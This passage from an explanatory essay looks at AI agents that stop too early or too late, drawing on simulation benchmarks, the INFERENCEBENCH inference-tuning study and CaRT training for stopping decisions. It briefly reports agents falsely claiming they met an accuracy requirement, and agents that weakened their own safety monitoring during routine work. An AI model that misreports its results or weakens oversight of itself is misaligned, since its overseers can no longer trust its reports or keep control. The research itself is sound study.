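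The model used about 15,000 times as much computation as it needed, and 87 per cent of that went on the last attempt, which failed. The error had been growing since the fourth attempt, so there was reason to stop even if the goal was the most accurate result possible. Cao and colleagues call this a misunderstanding of the instructions, but their instructions may have encouraged it. For a similar task, they told the model to begin with a fairly coarse grid because it would "gradually refine the solution".

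Other models stopped when they should have continued. In a heat simulation, one model got an error of exactly zero after one solver iteration and reported success, although such a result suggests that the solver had barely started. Another made eight attempts to get an error below 0.0003. Its best was 0.000307, but it stopped and claimed to have met the requirement.

The researchers chose these runs as examples, so the runs don't show how common each mistake is. Across the benchmark, models that could make repeated attempts succeeded on 66 to 81 per cent of tasks, but typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a program that simply tried settings in order. This was partly because they stopped late and partly because they tended to start with needlessly fine grids. The five models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

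A team of agents can do too much work even if every member does its job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which some agents search for answers and another verifies them. The verifier keeps rejecting the answers, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own safety monitoring during routine work. It named over-persistence as one possible cause but had no satisfying explanation.

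A model can also keep reasoning within a single answer after it has first reached the correct result. The model that kept recalculating the dog food did this after Han and colleagues had pushed it towards the negative end of the functional welfare axis.

### Settling for the first thing that works

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave agents two hours, one graphics processor and a free choice of software to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible. The instructions were to keep improving until time ran out, and a program restarted any agent that finished early. The agents therefore could not end the task early, but they could still stick with one approach.

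In 94 per cent of the 180 runs, the final system used the software package vLLM. The median run tried only one combination of settings other than the defaults, 31 per cent of runs tried none, and 2 per cent tried three or more. The agents knew of other techniques. In 96 per cent of runs they mentioned quantization, which speeds up a model by storing its numbers less precisely. But they rarely tested these ideas in controlled comparisons. The best agent made the model 8.1 times as fast as the starting system, while an automatic search through vLLM's settings, given the same two hours, made it 11.5 times as fast.

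Extra time did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a speed-up of 2.4 in one hour and 3.4 in two, but only 3.2 in eight. Longer runs more often ended with a broken or invalid system, partly because agents had more time to overwrite settings that worked. Claude Opus 4.6's final systems had an overall speed-up of 3.9, but the best working systems it had measured during the same runs had a speed-up of 7.8. It would have done better to keep a good system once it had one, even though agents in general explored too little.

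Better instructions helped Claude Opus 4.7 much more than GPT-5.4. The instructions were to measure the starting speed, change one setting at a time, record every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With them, Claude delivered a valid system in 11 of 12 runs instead of 5, and its overall speed-up rose from 2.3 to 8.6. GPT-5.4 had been more reliable to begin with, and its speed-up rose only from 5.1 to 5.5.

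### Teaching a model to stop

*CaRT*, from Carnegie Mellon University, trains models to recognise when they have enough information. In its simplified example, a patient reports chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling arms. A model that answers immediately wrongly diagnoses a heart attack. If it first checks for stress, the patient reports episodes of terror and a racing heart, and the model correctly diagnoses a panic attack. If the questioning continues, the patient mentions that their father had a heart attack, and the model returns to the wrong diagnosis. The extra question makes the answer worse, whereas each check in the earlier table improved it.

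The training examples come in pairs, which the researchers build in four steps:

1. They find a point in a conversation where the model would give the right diagnosis at least 50 per cent of the time if it stopped.
2. They change the conversation slightly, for example by replacing the question about stress with an uninformative one, so that the model would be right less than 30 per cent of the time.
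3. They add a written explanation of why the model should stop in the original conversation and continue in the changed one.
4. They train the model to reproduce both decisions and their explanations.

Before this training, the model's probability of stopping stayed low whatever it had learned from the patient. Ordinary training on examples of good stopping taught it to stop more often as the conversation got longer, even though a long conversation can still lack the crucial fact. The two conversations in a pair can be equally long, so the model has to use their content to tell them apart.

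*CaRT* reports that the trained model asked fewer questions and made more correct diagnoses, including in dermatology, which it was not trained on. It also solved more competition mathematics problems with fewer tokens. Both the pairs and the explanations helped, but the pairs helped more. The 50 per cent cut-off acts as an aspiration level, and a designer might want a much higher one for real patients. The pairs also leave out cases between 30 and 50 per cent, where deciding whether to stop is hardest.

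A developer can also put a stopping rule in the program that runs the agent. In the fluid simulation, stopping when the error began to rise would have used 703 million units of computation, about 260 times the 2.7 million needed to stop at the first accurate result.

Another possible rule is to stop when successive versions hardly differ. This would have stopped most of GPT-5.1's longer runs in Stroganov's experiment, where consecutive prompts usually shared at least 85 per cent of their words. It would not have stopped GPT-4o, whose consecutive prompts typically shared only about half, even when the changes made no real difference. For such an agent, the rule has to compare results instead of wording. Whatever the rule, the program should save the best result so far, which would have doubled Claude Opus 4.6's speed-up in *INFERENCEBENCH*.

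### The part played by prediction errors

None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning from prediction errors. The models' weights did not change during the runs, so GPT-4o mini was not learning from errors when it kept trying to satisfy a need that was already satisfied. Its earlier training could still have given it that tendency, but that training included far more than reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, and that alone could teach it to continue a series such as 310, 315, 320.

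The reward is another possible cause, because an agent rewarded only for success has a reason to recheck its work whether or not its training subtracts a baseline. Prompts also matter, as the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-4 show. *CaRT* changed a model's stopping point by training it to imitate examples, without using reward prediction errors.

All six models in Stroganov's experiment had the same instructions and tools, so the differences between them must come from something other than the task. But the models differ in pretraining data, rewards and the hidden settings that their providers add, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these. A better test would train several copies of one model on the same questions, some on raw scores and others on scores minus a baseline, with a length penalty for some of the copies in each group. If learning from prediction errors makes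 agents insatiable, the copies with a baseline should keep working longer after reaching a correct answer. Given the mathematics of baselines, the length penalty would probably make the larger difference.
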